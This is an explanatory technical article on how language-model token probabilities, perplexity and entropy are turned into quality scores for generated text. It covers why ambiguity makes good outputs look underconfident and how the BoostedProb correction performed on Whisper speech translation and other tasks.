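# Token Probability as a Measure of the Quality of Generated Text

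## What a token probability is and how it becomes a score for a text

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text, given the words so far. It writes by picking one of these words, adding it to the text and repeating the process, so each word of the finished text has a probability that the model gave it just before writing it. Engineers and researchers often combine these probabilities into a single score and treat it as a measure of how good the text is. A translation service might use the score to flag doubtful sentences, or a company might use it to decide which chatbot answers a person should check. How far the score can be trusted depends on how it is calculated, what "good" means for the task, and how many good wordings share the probability.

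### Tokens and the next-token distribution

Language models process and generate text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. Most common English words are single tokens, but words in other languages are split more often. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. The number of tokens affects any score that multiplies or averages their probabilities.

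Jurafsky and Martin illustrate prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for". In their example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. This list is the next-token distribution. A real one covers the model's whole vocabulary, with most probabilities close to zero. If the model writes "all", it computes a new distribution for the longer text, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. Many systems draw each token at random in proportion to the probabilities instead of always choosing the most probable one, so they would continue the original phrase with "that" about eight times in a hundred.

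The probabilities come from a function called softmax. The last layer of the model produces a raw score for every token, which can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

p(token) = e^(score of the token) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

If three tokens have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always sum to one, so a token can gain probability only if others lose it.

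### Combining the tokens

The chain rule of probability turns these single steps into a probability for a whole text. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same book, work through an example by hand. Their model predicts each word from only the one before it, using counts of word pairs in 9,332 queries to an old restaurant-guide system in Berkeley. For "I want English food", the model gives 0.25 to "I" at the start of a sentence, 0.33 to "want" after "I", 0.0011 to "English" after "want", 0.5 to "food" after "English", and 0.68 to the sentence ending there. The product is 0.000031. They leave "I want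 Chinese food" as an exercise. With 0.0065 for "Chinese" and 0.52 for the "food" that follows, the product is 0.00019, about six times as high. The two sentences are equally good English, but the second scores higher because people in Berkeley asked for Chinese food more often.

Products of this kind soon become too small for a computer to store accurately, so in practice programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The sum carries the same information. From there, researchers have several ways to reach one number:

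| Score | Calculation | "I want English food" | "I want Chinese food" | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Product of all token probabilities | 0.000031 | 0.00019 | Falls as tokens are added |
| Average log-probability | Sum of the logarithms ÷ number of tokens | −2.08 | −1.71 | No direct penalty |
| Perplexity | e^(−average log-probability); lower is better | 8.0 | 5.6 | No direct penalty |
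| Arithmetic mean | Sum of the probabilities ÷ number of tokens | 0.352 | 0.357 | No direct penalty |
| Minimum | Lowest single token probability | 0.0011 | 0.0065 | Can fall but never rise |

Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability, so the two measures rank texts the same way. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens at each step. The arithmetic mean of the token probabilities is nearly the same for the two sentences, because one very small probability hardly changes it.

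The product penalises longer texts. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each multiply to 0.12, while five tokens at 0.7 each give 0.17, even though the model was more confident in every token of the longer text. Averaging removes this penalty, but the score still depends on length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) compared scores with output length for Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, in translation, summarisation and school mathematics. Longer outputs looked less certain by the product and more certain by perplexity. Translation quality hardly changed with length, so both trends were spurious for translation. In mathematics, length is related to quality because wrong solutions tend to be longer. *TokUR* (2025) found that log-probability was worse at detecting faulty reasoning when divided by length, and that length alone was a competitive predictor of faulty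 reasoning. Researchers still disagree about which version is fairest, particularly for translation.

An average also hides which words had low probabilities. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, describe two English translations of Estonian sentences. Professional translators gave one 62 points out of 100 and the other 1. The translations' average log-probabilities were −0.50 and −0.48, so the worse translation scored slightly higher. In that translation, the model had given high probabilities to the common grammatical words and low probabilities to the words that carried the meaning.

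Taking the minimum avoids this dilution, but the score then depends on one token. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, point out that this token may be a rare but correct name, or a fragment of a word that the model splits oddly. As a compromise, they average the confidence over each pair of neighbouring words and use the lowest average as the score.

### Entropy

All the scores above read off the probability of the token that the model wrote. Entropy measures how widely the whole distribution is spread over its options. For one step it is

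H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

with one term for every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. For the four options after "So long and thanks for" it comes to 1.21, which is the uncertainty of a free choice among about 3.4 equally likely tokens. One step later, where "the" has 0.77, it drops to 0.71, or about two tokens. Averaging over all the steps gives the mean token entropy of a text.

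Entropy describes the distribution before the model chooses a token, so it is 1.21 whether the next word turns out to be "all" or "that". Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, name this as entropy's weakness for judging quality, because a random draw can land on a very improbable token at a step where the entropy is low, and the entropy is the same as if the draw had landed on a likely one.

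Some researchers compute entropy over whole answers rather than single tokens. Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so they have to estimate the entropy from a sample. In *Probabilities Are All You Need*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) generate ten answers to each question and estimate the entropy from the most probable ones.

### Scoring without an answer key

Quality estimation means scoring an output without a correct answer to compare it with. This is the normal situation once a system is in use. For example, people usually use machine translation because they don't already have a correct translation.

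Token probability requires the least extra computation of any available method, because the model already computes it when generating text. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, note that scores of this kind do not make generation slower or more expensive. The alternatives require several answers to the same question, a second model as judge, or a scoring model trained on human ratings. The main practical obstacle is that many companies that sell the use of a model over the internet do not provide its token probabilities.

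A model can also score any text it did not write, including text by a human or another system, through forced decoding. The program feeds the text in token by token and, at each position, records the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, even if the model gives another token a higher probability. Researchers rely on forced decoding because human ratings are expensive and usually belong to translations that already exist. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) tests models on their own translations and on translations they did not produce.

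### What counts as quality

"Quality" has several meanings in this research, and a score that tracks one may not track another. In translation it mostly means adequacy, which is how well the output carries the meaning of the original. Fomicheva and colleagues had at least three professional translators mark each sentence from 0 to 100. Marks up to 10 meant an incorrect translation, 30 to 50 one with major mistakes, 51 to 69 one that conveys the overall meaning but has typos or grammatical errors, and above 90 a perfect one. When the marks for a sentence differed by more than 30 points, a mark from another rater replaced the most extreme one. Translation systems can produce fluent sentences with the wrong meaning, and these get low marks on this scale. A story has no original to match, and a human rating of it records how well the reader thought it was written.

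For questions with a definite answer, quality means correctness, and a response is usually either correct or incorrect. Bouchard and Chauhan count a response as a failure if any of its content is non-factual, however well it reads.

Many experiments use a program instead of a human judge. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as correct if its overlap in wording with the human-written reference answer passes a fixed threshold. In their 2025 experiments on summaries, Dinh and Niehues treated a summary's average log-probability under another language model as its true quality. A good result there partly shows that two models agree, which is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

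### Ranking, calibration and what a correlation is worth

A user may want a score that ranks better texts higher, or a calibrated score, which means that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. Halving every calibrated score would keep the ranking but lose the calibration. Sequence probability cannot be calibrated for all but the shortest texts. "I want English food" has a sequence probability of 0.000031, which is clearly not the chance that it is a flawless sentence. A raw score can still be converted into a calibrated one. *LProp* (2026) does this for one of its uncertainty scores, using the raw value to rank and a fitted curve to turn it into a probability of failure. When quality is a mark out of 100, answers are not simply right or wrong, so a score has no frequency of right answers to match, and Vashurin and colleagues prefer a ranking measure for that reason.

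Most of the evidence on ranking is a correlation between score and quality, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman correlation uses the ranks of the values, so it is the same for a probability and its logarithm, while Pearson can differ a good deal between the two. When answers are marked only right or wrong, many papers instead report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

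If scores and quality both follow bell curves, the correlation between them determines how often the higher-scoring of two random texts is the better one. This happens about 56 times in 100 at a correlation of 0.2, 67 times at 0.5, and 50 times with no correlation. A score with a correlation of 0.2 is therefore of some use for deciding which of a thousand translations to check first, but close to useless for deciding whether a particular one is safe to print. At 0.5 the sorting is much more useful, but the higher-scoring text is still the worse one in a third of comparisons. In the 2026 tests by Dinh and Niehues, ordinary softmax probability had correlations of between 0.13 and 0.21 with the quality of models' own translations.

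These figures depend on the test as well as the score. Fomicheva and colleagues measured 0.65 for Romanian to English but only 0.21 for English to German. They attributed the gap mainly to the German translations being nearly all good, which left little variation to detect. Grouping answers before computing a correlation also affects the result. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, give Spearman correlations for some results but rely largely on a Pearson correlation computed after sorting answers into ten equal groups and averaging within each. This shows a trend clearly, but the averaging removes the scatter between single answers, so a value near 1 does not mean the score is reliable for any one answer.

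### Why probability might track quality at all

Fomicheva and colleagues state the working assumption that the more confident a translation system is, the better its translation. The usual reason given is that a model learns its probabilities from what people have written, most of which is competent, and developers filter out some of the worst of it. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a well-trained model gives "Charles" a high probability because its training text contains many questions followed by their answers. Later training also raises the probability of responses that human or machine judges preferred. Zenn and Geiping call it natural to expect more probable text to be better, but they consider this too simple.

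Token probability has long been useful in practice as a score for text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of speech recognisers, which have to decide between "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish". The more probable string of words is a good guide to which is right. Dinh and Niehues give a newer example, in which OpenAI's speech model Whisper translates spoken Vietnamese into English. When Whisper correctly wrote "elephants", it had given the word a high probability. When it wrote "raccoons" although the speaker had said giraffes, every option at that step had a low probability.

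## How training divides probability among equally good words

At another step in the same Vietnamese recording, Whisper could continue with a comma, "like" or "such as". Dinh and Niehues considered all three reasonable, but each had a much lower probability than "elephants" because the three shared most of the total. In their 2026 paper, they call this ambiguity-induced underconfidence, meaning that a good output has a low probability because the total is divided among several good outputs. They trace it to the way language models are built and trained, using an example small enough to work through by hand.

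### One German sentence, two translations

Suppose the training data for a translation model contains "Ich werde anfangen" twice, translated once as "I will begin" and once as "I will start". Both translations are correct. After "I will", the model has to divide its probability between "begin", "start" and the rest of the vocabulary, so it can't give both words a high probability.

One is softmax. Its outputs sum to one, so if "begin" has 0.9, "start" can have at most 0.1.

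Each training example has a single reference, the human-written translation, and the training program treats the reference's next word as right and every other word in the vocabulary as wrong. If one reference uses "begin" where another uses "start", the program treats each word as right in one example and wrong in the other, and neither example shows that both words are fine.

Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss. With softmax, the loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reference word. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A model that puts nearly all the probability on "begin" therefore has a very low loss on one of the two examples and a very high loss on the other.

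Now suppose translators write "begin" in 60% of cases and "start" in 40%. (Real training data rarely repeats a sentence often enough to fix such a percentage, but a model responds similarly to similar sentences, so the 60% can come from many different sentences in which the same choice comes up.) If p is the probability of "begin" and "start" has the rest, the average loss is

L(p) = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

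The slope of this curve is −0.6/p + 0.4/(1 − p), which is zero when 0.6(1 − p) = 0.4p, or p = 0.6. The loss there is 0.673, compared with 0.693 at p = 0.5, 0.984 at p = 0.9 and 1.848 at p = 0.99. High confidence in "begin" therefore increases the loss, even though "begin" is a good translation. Any probability given to a third word would be wasted, since no translator in the example uses one.

The same holds for any number of options. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) describes the ideal model under cross-entropy as one that exactly reproduces the distribution of its training data. Such a model would give five equally common wordings a probability of 0.2 each. A larger model or more data brings the probability of "begin" closer to 0.6 but not beyond it, so neither removes the problem.

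A word's probability also measures how often people write it, which is only loosely related to how good the word is. "Start" at 0.4 is as good a translation as "begin" at 0.6. Wagner and Abend cite earlier research in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, because people rarely bother to write that a banana is yellow.

### Sigmoid outputs and label smoothing

Dinh and Niehues show that replacing softmax with the sigmoid function doesn't help if training still marks one word right and all the others wrong. The sigmoid, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)), turns each word's raw score into a probability independently of the other words, so "begin" and "start" could in principle both have a probability of 0.99.

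The usual loss for independent outputs adds −log p for the reference word and −log(1 − p) for each of the others. "Begin" is the reference word in 60% of the examples and not in the other 40%, so its average loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p). This is the same curve as before, with its lowest point at 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.4 for "start". The two probabilities again sum to one, although the sigmoid function doesn't require it.

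Correcting the labels while keeping softmax also leaves the probabilities low. If every example marked both "begin" and "start" as right, the loss would be −log p(begin) − log p(start), which under softmax is lowest when each word has a probability of 0.5. Softmax and the marking of good alternatives as wrong are each enough to keep the probabilities down, so a solution has to address both. Dinh and Niehues's method, the Sigmoid Head, does this by using sigmoid outputs and not marking likely alternatives as wrong.

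Developers often use label smoothing, which changes the target from 1 for the reference word and 0 for the rest to, for example, 0.9 for the reference word and 0.1 spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. Dinh and Niehues accept that this reduces the conflict between the two examples, but each example still has one preferred word. Smoothing also makes the probability a slightly worse quality score. The best value for "begin" drops from 0.6 to about 0.54 and for "start" from 0.4 to about 0.36, while the other 0.1 is spread over tens of thousands of words that are nearly all wrong.

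### How a good text comes to score below a bad one

A single word with a probability of 0.6 does little harm, but these reductions accumulate over a text. For example, suppose a good text and a bad text each have 20 tokens. The good text has ten steps at which two words are equally suitable, with a probability of 0.5 each, and ten at which the model gives the only suitable word a probability of 1. The bad text has a probability of 1 at every step except one, where the model gave the right word 0.95 but picked a wrong word with a probability of 0.05.

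| Score | Good text | Bad text | Text rated better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.001 | 0.05 | Bad |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.86 | Bad |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.75 | 0.95 | Bad |
| Mean token entropy (lower means more certain) | 0.35 | 0.01 | Bad |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.05 | Good |

The geometric mean is the average log-probability converted back into a probability. These texts are equally long, so the geometric mean ranks them in the same order as the product of their token probabilities. Entropy is the worst of these measures because it doesn't depend on which word the model drew.

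Ten choices between two equally likely words allow 1,024 different texts. In this example, all of them are good and the model is certain to write one, but each has a probability of only 1 in 1,024.

Five open choices are enough to reverse the ranking, since 0.5 to the fifth power is about 0.03, which is below 0.05. With ten, the product would rank the texts correctly only if the wrong word had a probability below about 0.001.

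The problem is smaller when the candidates are alternative translations of the same sentence. If a wrong word with probability 0.05 replaced one of the good text's certain words, the product would fall from 0.001 to 0.00005, which would rank the two versions correctly. Both versions contain the same ten choices between equally good words, so those choices lower both products by the same factor. That factor varies when a company scores translations of a thousand different sentences to find the ones that need checking, because some sentences have more equally good translations than others.

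### Examples from real translations

Dinh and Niehues found the same pattern in German sentences translated into English for a 2023 research competition. They scored the translations with Tower Instruct v2, an open model with seven billion parameters that specialises in translation, and looked for good translations with very low scores. These are some of the words responsible:

| Word in the translation | Its probability | Valid alternatives | Total for all the valid words listed |
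|---|---|---|---|
| Brief (note) | 0.19 | Short 0.40, A 0.34, Quick 0.04 | 0.97 |
| workmanship | 0.30 | processing 0.57, handling 0.03, crafting 0.02, manufacturing 0.02 | 0.94 |
| odor | 0.03 | smell 0.51, odour 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Switch (to the next program step) | 0.05 | Proceed 0.12, Continue and Move 0.10 each, Go 0.09, Advance 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Budgetary (policy) | 0.01 | Budget 0.52 | 0.53 |

The human scores for the sentences with "Brief", "workmanship", "odor" and "Switch" were all at least 0.96 out of 1. The softmax score for the "Brief" sentence was 0.02, and the score for the "Switch" sentence rounded to zero.

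"Brief" fits the begin/start argument almost perfectly, because training divides probability between it and the equally good "short". The model gave 97% of its probability to good openings, but much of that went to "A", after which the next word could still be "short" or "brief". "Odor" also shares probability with its British spelling, "odour".

The last three rows fit less well. The valid words listed account for only a little over half of the probability, so either many other good words were further down the list or the model gave substantial probability to bad ones. "Budgetary" is also only about a fiftieth as likely as "Budget", so the two don't share probability equally. Raw probability depends heavily on which word English writers prefer, even when the rarer word is acceptable.

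These rows also count against the minimum score, the only one that got the 20-token example right. "Odor", "Switch" and "Budgetary" are all good words, but none has a probability above 0.05, the probability of the invented wrong word. A rule that flagged every text containing a token at 0.05 or less would flag all three translations.

Dinh and Niehues picked these sentences by hand to show where softmax fails and their own method succeeds, so we can't tell from them how common such cases are. The softmax score of 0.07 for the sentence with "odor" is also odd, because the probabilities of "odor" and "persistent" (0.35) alone multiply to 0.01.

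### Is the model really underconfident?

In the begin/start example, the model gives "begin" a probability of 0.6, and "begin" comes next 60% of the time, so the probability is perfectly calibrated as a forecast of the next word. It is underconfident only if a reader takes it as the chance that "begin" is an acceptable translation, which is 1. A higher probability would overstate how often people write "begin" there. Dinh and Niehues (2025) are careful to write that ambiguity makes a model "appear underconfident".

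There is good evidence that real models are often calibrated in this sense. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) review earlier studies and conclude that base models, trained only to predict text, typically give accurate next-token probabilities. They expect this because training should find easy improvements. If a model were right only 60% of the time when it gave a probability of 70%, for example, lowering those probabilities would reduce the loss.

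Next-token calibration is useful when one token is the whole answer, as with the letters of a multiple-choice question. It is less useful when a model can answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", because the probability is divided among these wordings. That division can also change with the prompt. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a medical assistant that can write "urgent review" or "immediate escalation", which mean the same thing. The phrases have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under a reworded prompt with the same information. The probability of "urgent review" drops by more than half, but the probability of the shared meaning is 0.60 both times.

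The derivation of 0.6 assumes cross-entropy training, but many models in use have also been trained on rewards. Wagner and Abend point out that this training scores single responses, and that a model gets the most reward by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier probabilities. If "begin" and "start" receive exactly the same reward, that penalty keeps them at 0.6 and 0.4. But if raters like "begin" slightly more, training can push its probability close to 1 and that of "start" close to 0, although "start" is as correct as before.

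Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained further on example responses with cross-entropy, and one also trained on preferences between pairs of responses. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether the share of the largest group matched how often that group was right. The first two versions were better calibrated than the third, which was badly miscalibrated. The test covered whole answers rather than single tokens, but it suggests that the probabilities of a post-trained model may no longer follow the proportions in any body of text. Across their wider tests, such models were mostly overconfident.

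Part of the difficulty is that people use token probability for different purposes, which require different values. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates a list of past results should give "heads" a probability of 0.6. A model that guesses the next toss should always write "heads", because that is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads and tails in a 60:40 ratio would be right only 52% of the time. Quality estimation needs a third value, the probability that a given response is good enough.

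### Uncertainty from the data and uncertainty from ignorance

Statisticians call the uncertainty in the begin/start example aleatoric. It exists because there is more than one right answer, so training can't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has failed to learn, and better training can reduce it. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with two medical questions. The hormone lacking in type 1 diabetes is insulin, so a model that spreads its probability over several hormones hasn't learned the answer. Several drugs are suitable for type 2 diabetes, including metformin and the sulfonylureas, so a well-informed model should spread its probability over them.

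Tomov and colleagues split the cross-entropy loss into these two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy of the true distribution + gap between the true distribution and the model's

The entropy is the aleatoric part, and the gap (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the epistemic part. In the begin/start example, the lowest possible loss was 0.673, which is the entropy of a 60:40 split. At that loss the gap is zero, and the model has nothing left to learn about this choice.

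A more confident model can have a larger gap between its probabilities and the true distribution. In one of their test questions, the model must name a princess in the film *Frozen*. They estimated the true distribution by counting how often each name appeared with the relevant facts in a body of text, and got 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. A model with those probabilities has an entropy of 0.63 and a gap of zero. A model with 0.99 on Elsa has an entropy of 0.06 and a gap of 0.89. In this case, it would be a mistake to pick the model with lower entropy as the better informed.

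When a question has only one right answer, the true distribution has no entropy, and the gap is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. Tomov and colleagues prove that if the model's distribution is widely spread, the gap must then be large, and that if it is narrow, the gap is probably small, provided the model does well on average. This helps explain why uncertainty scores have looked good in earlier tests, most of which used questions with a single answer. On two sets of questions with several right answers, the methods Tomov and colleagues tried were close to random at estimating the gap.

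They also prove that no formula can recover the gap from the model's distribution alone. Suppose a model gives "begin" 0.6 and "start" 0.4. If translators use the words in those proportions, the gap is zero. If the context allows only "start", the gap is −log 0.4, or 0.92. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so any score calculated from it is the same too. This holds for any number of options and for every score in the table of 20-token texts. A correction that works from the distribution, such as Dinh and Niehues's BoostedProb, therefore has to assume that the options sharing the probability are good.

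The proof shows only that such pairs of cases exist, so an assumption can still be right most of the time. When Whisper wrote "raccoons" for giraffes, every option had a low probability, whereas a comma, "like" and "such as" stood out clearly from the other options. A few strong options may well indicate ambiguity more often than ignorance. But ambiguity can also look much like the raccoon case. In the sentence with "Switch", all six good verbs had probabilities of 0.12 or less.

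Another approach uses information from outside the distribution. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that the standard method wrongly predicts errors on ambiguous inputs, and adjusts the uncertainty score using a separate signal of how ambiguous the input is. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the training data to include two independent answers to each question, and trains the model to predict the second answer after seeing the first.

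A model might give heads a probability of 0.5 because it has learned that a coin is fair, or because it can't tell apart two equally common kinds of coin, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Both predictions are calibrated. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on a second toss of the same coin is still 0.5 for the fair coin. For the unknown coin it rises to 0.82, because the first result makes the 90% kind more likely. Johnson and colleagues prove that, for a model calibrated on pairs of outcomes, the size of this rise measures how far the true probabilities vary around its prediction.

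The same test would work on the German sentence. If a model has learned how translators render "anfangen", showing it that one of them wrote "begin" would leave its probability for "begin" at 0.6, whereas a model that has never learned the verb would raise that probability sharply. Johnson and colleagues got good results with ambiguous images, an artificial language task and a simple navigation task. The method is harder to apply to ordinary text because it needs two independent answers to the same prompt, and most training examples have only one.

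## Speech translation with Whisper: measuring the effect and correcting the score

Whisper can transcribe speech or translate it into English. A recording usually has one correct transcription but many correct translations. If good alternatives lower the probability of a good output, Whisper should give its chosen tokens lower probabilities when it translates than when it transcribes. Dinh and Niehues tested this in 2025 with Whisper Large V3 on sentences from Fleurs, a public collection of speech in many languages.

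### Transcription against translation

Most of the tokens Whisper chose had a probability close to 1 when it transcribed, but the probabilities were spread much more widely when it translated. Dinh and Niehues also counted the dominant tokens, those whose probability at a given step is clearly higher than the rest. They usually found one per step in transcription and often more than one in translation.

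The lower probabilities may also arise because translation is harder than transcription, not only because it is more ambiguous. Dinh and Niehues therefore asked two students, both native Vietnamese speakers who had studied at university in English, to check the alternatives. For each of 50 samples, the students saw the original sentence, Whisper's output so far and the dominant tokens for the next step, and ticked every token that could validly come next. On average, they accepted 89% of the dominant tokens in Vietnamese-to-English translation and 67% in English transcription.

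So when several tokens stand out in a translation, most of them are good, which supports the ambiguity explanation. The 67% is harder to reconcile with the paper's statement that only translation produces groups of more than one token. If each transcription step had one valid token and the group always contained it, 67% would mean an average of 1.5 tokens per group. If every group had only one token, some of those tokens must have been wrong.

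The check was small and tested only whether a token fits the text before it. In one sample, Whisper had written "The ancient culture and culture" where the speaker had said "cultures and tribes". "Had" is a valid next word after that text, but the translation is already wrong. The students also saw only tokens from the dominant group, so they couldn't point out good words outside it.

### How BoostedProb works

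Dinh and Niehues's correction, BoostedProb, gives a dominant token the combined probability of its whole group. That sum can be close to 1 however many good words share the probability. The calculation at each step is as follows:

1. Sort the probabilities of all tokens from highest to lowest.
2. Calculate the drop from each probability to the next.
3. Mark a drop as significant if it is larger than 30% of the higher probability and also larger than 0.005.
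4. Find the last significant drop. Every token above it is dominant.
5. If the model wrote a dominant token, score it with the sum of all the dominant probabilities. Otherwise, score it with its own probability.

The score for a text is the average of its token scores. The 0.005 minimum is needed because probabilities far down the list are tiny and can easily drop by 30% from one to the next without separating good words from bad. Dinh and Niehues tried 15 pairs of thresholds on separate data with three models. They used 30% and 0.005 everywhere because that pair was best or close to best each time.

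The translation that begins with "Brief note", which Dinh and Niehues scored with Tower, shows how the rule works. Assume that every token after the top four had a probability below 0.005:

| Token | Probability | Drop to the next token | Drop must exceed | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.120 | No |
| A | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.102 | Yes |
| Brief | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.057 | Yes |
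| Quick | 0.04 | More than 0.035 | 0.012 | Yes |

No later drop can exceed 0.005, so the last significant drop comes after "Quick". All four tokens are dominant, and the score of "Brief" rises from 0.19 to 0.97. Cutting at the first significant drop would have left "Brief" out of the group.

The rule does less well on the two invented 20-token texts. The good text has ten steps at which two suitable words have a probability of 0.5 each. Both words are dominant and their probabilities sum to 1, so every token now scores 1 and the average rises from 0.75 to 1. In the bad text, the model wrote a wrong word with probability 0.05 when the right word had 0.95. The drops from 0.95 to 0.05 and from 0.05 to the zeros below it are both significant, so the wrong word is also dominant and its score rises from 0.05 to 1. The two texts now tie, which is better than ranking the bad one higher, but BoostedProb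 has removed the penalty for the error as well as the penalty for ambiguity.

The two texts tie only because no word is less probable than the wrong one, but real distributions have longer tails. Suppose the right word had a probability of 0.80 and the other 0.20 were spread in small steps over wrong words at 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.025 and so on. Only the drop after the right word would then be significant. The wrong word would keep its score of 0.05, so the bad text would average 0.95 and the good text would score higher. Whether BoostedProb detects an error depends on how the probabilities below the wrong word's decrease.

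The same dependence affects the example on the PyPI page for *BoostedProb*, Dinh and Niehues's free code. Four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05. The second token scores 0.90 and the third scores 0.05. These scores look right, but they depend on the vocabulary having only four tokens, so that no drop follows the last one. With a fifth token at zero, the published rule would make all four dominant and give each a score of 1.

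### Results for Whisper

Dinh and Niehues then measured how well each score tracked quality. The figures below are Pearson correlations for the three languages that Whisper both transcribed and translated:

| Spoken language | Transcription, raw probability | Transcription, BoostedProb | Translation, raw probability | Translation, entropy | Translation, BoostedProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.346 | 0.378 | 0.213 | 0.402 | 0.385 |
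| Spanish | 0.375 | 0.383 | 0.193 | 0.295 | 0.319 |
| Chinese | 0.375 | 0.396 | 0.053 | 0.387 | 0.424 |

BoostedProb adds between 0.01 and 0.03 to the correlation in transcription and between 0.13 and 0.37 in translation. The ambiguity argument predicts this pattern. When only one token is dominant, the group's sum is that token's probability, so there is nothing to correct. In English, which Whisper only transcribed, the correlation went from 0.363 to 0.364. In Vietnamese-to-English translation, it went from 0.112 to 0.417.

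The transcription and translation columns are not strictly comparable because the two tasks had different measures of quality. The measure for transcription was the word error rate, which counts the words that differ from the correct text. The measure for translation was the score from XCOMET-XL, a separate model that compares a translation with the original and a human reference.

Entropy did far better than raw probability in all these translation tests, and beat BoostedProb in German. But ambiguity should damage entropy at least as much as raw probability, because several equally good options raise the entropy of a step. Something other than ambiguity must therefore explain much of raw probability's poor results. Length may be part of the reason, since the first version of Dinh and Niehues's paper describes the raw score as a product over all tokens and entropy as an average.

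### Other models and tasks

Dinh and Niehues ran the same comparison on text translation, summaries of news articles and school mathematics problems. An earlier version of their paper covers 16 combinations of model, task and language. These are the average correlations:

| Task | Combinations | Raw probability | Entropy | BoostedProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech translation | 4 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
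| Text translation | 6 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Summaries | 3 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| All | 16 | 0.092 | 0.221 | 0.286 |

The published version adds university exam questions, which lower the overall averages slightly, to 0.083, 0.208 and 0.268.

BoostedProb had a higher correlation than raw probability in all 16 combinations. The evidence that it does better than entropy is weaker, because more than half of its average lead of 0.065 comes from one case. When the translation model DeltaLM translated Chinese into English, entropy had a correlation of 0.082 and BoostedProb had 0.688. Without that case, the average lead is about 0.03.

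BoostedProb may beat entropy because entropy rises when several good words share the probability, while their total probability stays the same. This is a likelier explanation than the one Dinh and Niehues suggest, that BoostedProb takes into account which token the model wrote. Their explanation can't be right for most of their models, which always wrote the most probable token. If any token is dominant, that one is, so for these models BoostedProb depends on the distribution alone, just as entropy does. The exceptions are Whisper and DeltaLM, which used beam search. Beam search follows several partial outputs at once and can end up with a token that wasn't the most probable at its step.

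When the two scores judge text that the model did not write, the choice of token does matter.

### Automatic and human ratings

Most of these correlations are between BoostedProb and another program's scores. For translation this is a reasonable shortcut, since earlier work by Dinh and colleagues found that scoring models with access to a reference were good enough to rank methods that work without one. Dinh and Niehues acknowledge that nobody has shown the same for summaries or answers to questions.

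The main measure for those tasks was BARTScore, the probability that BART, a small language model from 2019, assigns to an output given the input. BARTScore doesn't measure whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. All three scores failed to predict BARTScore for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested. Every correlation for its summaries and mathematics answers was between −0.001 and 0.006.

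These near-zero results may have more to do with BARTScore than with Llama. For the same model and mathematics test, the correlation for entropy fell from 0.377 in the first version of the paper to 0.005 later, although entropy has no thresholds that could have changed. The first version describes BARTScore as an average log-probability, while the later ones call it a probability. The probability of a long text is almost zero whether the text is good or bad, so a Pearson correlation would have very little variation to measure.

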